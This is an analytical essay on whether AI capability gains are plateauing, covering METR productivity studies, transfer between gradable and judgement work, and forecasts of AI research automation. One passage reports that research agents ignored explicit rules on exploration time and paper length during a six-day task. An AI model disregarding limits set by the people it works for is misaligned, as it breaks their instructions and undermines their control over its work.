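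METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. This time, returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New participants were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR considered the new estimates unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. AI probably helped less with the remaining tasks, so the true saving was probably larger than estimated. Assigning AI use at random didn't prevent the same problem of a changing task mix, because METR could only randomize the tasks that developers chose to submit.

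### Three causes of the gap between tests and work

A model that scores well on tests may do less well in real work because its skills don't transfer, because it is unreliable, or because something other than the model limits the result. These causes have different remedies, and only the first two are weaknesses of the model.

If transfer is weak, the agent lacks something that the work requires and the test doesn't. Repeated attempts will mostly fail, but training on that kind of work should help. The agents in the research experiment fit this description quite well, since they could do the engineering but were poor at deciding which results deserved more effort. The rejected software changes fit it too, because passing tests and writing code that others can maintain are different skills.

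If a model is unreliable, repeated attempts at the same task will have mixed results. The research agents also showed signs of unreliability when they ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. Current models can follow such rules on short tasks, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain why the agents failed to follow them over six days.

A workplace success rate usually can't separate these two causes, because the agent does each task once. OpenAI's 25% success rate for serving code could mean that agents always fail on three-quarters of the tasks, or that they fail unpredictably on all of them. Running the agents several times on the same sample of tasks would show which is closer to the truth. Developers would need to teach new skills in the first case, while in the second, better checking and more attempts could improve results a lot without new training.

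The third cause is a bottleneck elsewhere in the job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared how much code people produced with how much software they released. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't increase to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

The difference could arise even if the code is good, though poor code may account for some of it. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) while the other 64% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 77% of the original time and releases rise by 30%. The other work may include talking to customers, reviewing changes and waiting for approval. Extra code can also slow down review, because reviewers have more to read.

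OpenAI's September report describes similar limits in AI research, where a shortage of computing power can delay experiments however quickly agents write the code. Downloads are limited in a different way, because people need a reason to install a new program, and making software cheaper to write doesn't give them more time to use it.

Bottlenecks make economic output a poor measure of whether training still improves models. If a company's code changes wait two weeks for review, a much better model would hardly increase the amount of software it releases, so flat output would not be evidence of a plateau. If the company then hired more reviewers, its output could jump with the same model.

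## The arguments for and against a plateau

On the most plausible argument for a plateau, AI models will keep getting better at mathematics and programming but will hardly improve at most other professional work. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training mainly improves the skills it rewards.
2. Most professional work is hard to grade, so developers can't easily reward it.
3. Getting better at gradable work does little for work that is hard to grade.
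4. Gains outside the gradable fields will therefore level off.

### Andrew Ho, Adam Hunt and Andrew Ng

Three people who have made parts of this argument disagree about where it leads.

Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months and now builds training data sets. He believes that language models generalize poorly and that most economically important skills barely appear in their training data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. "Most work is highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment," he writes. A recording of an expert doing the job well doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show whether other approaches would have worked better or worse.

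Suppose an account manager saves a contract by phoning an unhappy client and offering a discount. A model can learn to copy her from a record of what she did. But in reinforcement learning (RL) the model tries other approaches, such as an email without a discount, and nobody can score that attempt without knowing how the client would have reacted. Andrew Ho expects AI laboratories to spend more than $100 billion in the coming years on data for particular skills.

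Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher whose view The Decoder also describes, thinks the latest models are becoming more specialised. They keep getting better at programming and advanced mathematics, he argues, while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. In his view, early language models were versatile only because they had trained on text about almost everything. RL works well for code because the rewards are clear and the data is plentiful, and most other fields have neither. Hunt is only about 40% confident in this view, and he accepts that a combination of specialised models might resemble general intelligence.

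Andrew Ng agrees that developers add skills one field at a time. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he notes that a model trained on the whole public web still struggles to write in styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably. But he doesn't predict a plateau, because he expects many separate improvements, helped by models' limited generalization, to keep progress rapid.

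### How well the premises hold up

The evidence is mixed on whether training mainly improves what it rewards. In the transfer experiments, training in law and finance improved a model's medical answers, but training in one simulated environment made a small model worse in others.

The word "mainly" also allows for substantial transfer. If models gained ten points a year at gradable work and three at everything else, the other fields would need more than three times as long to make the same progress, but they wouldn't level off. They would level off only if transfer were close to zero, or if training damaged other skills about as much as it helped them. Hunt's claim that language and logic are getting worse is therefore crucial to his case. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, which is evidence against a broad decline, though few of those tests measure the quality of a model's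 prose.

The claim that most professional work is hard to grade has better support, but developers can grade more of it than they could a few years ago. Rubrics now cover legal memos and investment analysis. However, the Remote Labor Index's automated judge was far too lenient with newer models, which shows that automated grading still needs much improvement.

Andrew Ho's plan implies that part of the difficulty is the price of data. $100 billion spread evenly over 1,000 occupations is $100 million each. If data bought at that price works, progress outside mathematics and programming will be expensive, but it won't plateau as long as developers are willing to pay. One of Ho's first products is data for complex analyses in bioinformatics, where, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only about 30% of the time. He has a commercial reason to believe that such data is necessary and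 effective.

There is much less evidence on whether skill at gradable work carries over to judgement. The transfer studies didn't isolate this effect. METR's judgement tasks show that current models are weak at designing evaluations, but not how fast they are improving.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives a theoretical reason to expect little transfer. In his position paper *LLMs can't jump*, which The Decoder summarises, he argues that language models are good at deduction and induction but fail at creative abduction, which means inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. A bookkeeper uses deduction to work out that an account doesn't balance, and induction to notice that the errors always come at the end of the month. Abduction would be coming up with an explanation unlike any in the textbooks. Zahavy suggests that models may need a simulated world in which they can act and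 see what would have happened otherwise.

If he is right, more of the current kind of training might do little for scientific discovery. But insurance clerks and most lawyers rarely need to come up with unprecedented explanations. They apply known rules to new facts, and Zahavy considers models good at that kind of reasoning.

The premises are a better argument for slow, uneven gains in work that requires judgement than for a plateau. Gains would stop only if training on one kind of work barely improved performance on others and developers ran out of affordable ways to grade more kinds of work.

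### Learning from few examples and on the job

Another argument for a limit is that people learn from far less practice than AI systems do. A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a driving licence in Florida, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions in simulation, and they still occasionally drive in circles.

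In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever similarly compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 hours. Both do well, but he expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first.

Patel's own argument that year was mainly about learning at work. He argued that employees are useful more because they build up knowledge of the job, examine their failures and make many small improvements than because of their raw intelligence. A model with fixed weights can do this only through its notes, so if a manager corrects its invoices in January and nobody records the correction, it will make the same mistake in December.

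Needing many examples and not learning on the job are separate weaknesses. A model that needs many examples can't easily learn a task with only a dozen, such as applying one firm's unusual pricing rules. A model that doesn't learn on the job might already know the rules from training, but its knowledge would be out of date whenever the firm changed them.

One reply is that broad training can substitute for fast learning. A teenager starts driving lessons with sixteen years' experience of watching objects move and people react. Likewise, a new task may resemble one of the thousands of kinds a model has already been trained on. Slow learning is also less of a handicap when many copies share the result. Waymo can use the same 200 million miles to train every car in its fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn separately.

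This reply works best for skills that many employers need. No developer is likely to collect 10,000 examples of how one small insurer handles flood claims, so the model would have to learn from the few that exist or from written instructions. This makes Patel's argument more convincing about replacing experienced employees than about whether models will improve at a profession's general skills.

New methods may also let models learn more like people do. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Transformer describes his alternative as a system that predicts a compressed summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. An agent could use such a "world model" to try out actions in simulation before taking them, and so need less real experience. A robot running a version of the system has moved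 objects it had never seen before. But so far this kind of planning is limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says Patel was among the people who shortened their timelines in November 2026 after METR published an assessment of progress at Anthropic. Patel could do this without giving up the argument about learning on the job, since faster AI research might also find a way for models to learn that way sooner.

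### The argument for broad gains

People who expect further training to bring general ability can also state their case in premises:

1. Scores on many different tests rise together.
2. As these scores rise, models also get better at professional work.
3. No limit to the rise has appeared.
4. More training will therefore make models capable at a wider range of work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) supports the claim that scores rise together, but it can't show why. It also contains mostly tasks with checkable answers. Naam calls this a selection bias, since tests that a machine can score favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Lee points out that people may disagree about whether a workplace task was done well even after someone has finished it, so nobody could write an answer key for it.

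However, scores have also risen on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, so the rise isn't confined to tasks that a program can check. The scales are too different to show whether models are improving equally fast on both kinds of task. The evaluators also judge a finished product made to somebody else's brief, so they don't test whether a model can work out what needs doing, which is often the hardest part of a manager's job.

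The link between the index and professional work is hard to establish from trends alone. Any two things that grow over several years will appear related, and developers may simply be spending more on training for both. Naam's comparison suggests that the index overstates what agents do reliably inside OpenAI and Google. But METR sees signs that Anthropic's version of the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' effects on real work, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's assessment.

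Transformer says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. That is true of the published record, but not seeing a limit is weak evidence that none is near. The invented S-curve for reinforcement learning from earlier, for example, starts at a pass rate of 20% and has a ceiling of 60%. The pass rate is 20.4% with one hundredth of the computation needed to reach the midpoint, 23.6% with one tenth, and 40% at the midpoint. Someone who had seen only these three results would conclude that progress was speeding up, although the next hundredfold increase in computation would bring the model almost to its ceiling.

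A better test is whether a predicted slowdown arrives. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates that models' time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of spending on computation. Ord's argument about the cost of RL supports a similar prediction, but later evidence from Anthropic counts against a slowdown.

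### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on pre-training, RL and computation. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. On 5 November, METR published the public version of its findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

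METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In passages that Zvi quotes, METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these reports as very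 weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls and because an individual's productivity isn't the same as the company's.

The result is relevant to a plateau because METR had expected diminishing returns to make such an acceleration difficult. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's ability grows with the logarithm of "effective computation", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently training uses it. If computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold, effective computation grows tenfold. To double the pace of improvement, effective computation has to grow a hundredfold a year, so if computation still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 25-fold.

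METR reported no strong diminishing returns. It also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Fast progress also doesn't rule out diminishing returns. Each improvement in method may bring a smaller gain than the last, while AI helps researchers find improvements so quickly that overall progress still speeds up.

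Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Zvi, that included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

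An outside group that sees the data and reaches its own conclusion provides better evidence than a company's announcement, but weaker than published data. METR also lists ways it could be wrong, including that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was a quarter higher than its pace in those years, the speed-up would be about 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

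### Why a faster pace need not mean broader ability

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report that METR warned the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

Suppose a company's models used to gain ten points a year at gradable tasks and four at judgement tasks, and now gain twenty and four. An index of gradable tasks would show that the rate of progress had doubled, although the models had become more specialised, as Hunt predicts. The index would show the same doubling if gains at judgement tasks had doubled too. METR's result is therefore strong evidence against a general plateau at Anthropic, but it hardly helps us choose between the two arguments about judgement work.

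Faster engineering could still broaden models' abilities indirectly. If developers have to build separate training environments for law, accounting and architecture, AI agents that build them faster would let a laboratory cover more professions in a year. OpenAI's agents still need help with most such tasks, so people do much of that work. Developers would also still need a way to judge the result. An agent could build a simulated client meeting in an afternoon, but someone would have to verify that the simulated client reacts as real clients do.

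### What the forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment came out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

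From METR's figures, they calculate that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% to so large an effect by November. They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |
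| Extending recent progress in "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because the methods draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic, and a single mistake could shift several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say there may be errors in the modelling, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

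Their method based on research taste depends most directly on transfer. Research taste is judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments. The method assumes that this judgement keeps improving at the recent pace of AI progress, but METR measured that pace on well-specified tasks. If taste improves more slowly than test scores, the forecast is too early. Models' current weakness in judgement doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how quickly their judgement is improving.

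The group has also struggled to decide how reliable an AI system needs to be. Its April forecast concerned an "automated coder", a system a company would keep over all its human programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had thought such a system would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

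The choice of starting point and growth rate can matter more than this requirement. A working year is about 2,000 hours. The table shows when models would reach an 80% horizon of that length under three assumptions, beginning in autumn 2026:

| Starting 80% horizon | Doubling time | One working year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours, estimated from test scores | 4 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 12 minutes, estimated from OpenAI's internal work | 4 months | Early 2031 |
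| 12 minutes, estimated from OpenAI's internal work | 18 months | About 2046 |

The slowest growth rate comes from the rough and quite uncertain calculation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold between March and October. The starting points may differ partly because some are measured in a newcomer's hours and others in an experienced employee's. Even so, the dates differ by 18 years depending on how reliability at work compares with performance on tests.

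In August the AI Futures Project began to favour forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers. These forecasts avoid the choice of a time horizon, but they rely on a different assumption about reliability. A speed-up measured while programmers are there to catch an agent's mistakes doesn't show when a company could do without the programmers.

Ng rejects the idea that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence in just a few years, and predicts "many more years of hard work". Zvi's forecast is much closer to the AI Futures Project's. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

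Ng agrees with Lifland and colleagues that models are improving quickly. They disagree about whether developers will have to keep supplying data and practice for each new kind of work, and about when agents will be reliable enough to work unsupervised. If models that get better at well-specified tasks also gain research judgement, and agents can work unsupervised, AI research could speed up sharply within a year or two. If Ng is right about how models acquire skills, people will remain involved for much longer.

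The faster forecast could be right even if ability doesn't carry over directly from mathematics to every profession. Models may need to become good at only one judgement-heavy job, AI research, and then find ways to train themselves for the others. But even if they invented a far better training method, they might still need information that exists only outside the laboratory, such as whether an unhappy client would have stayed without a discount.
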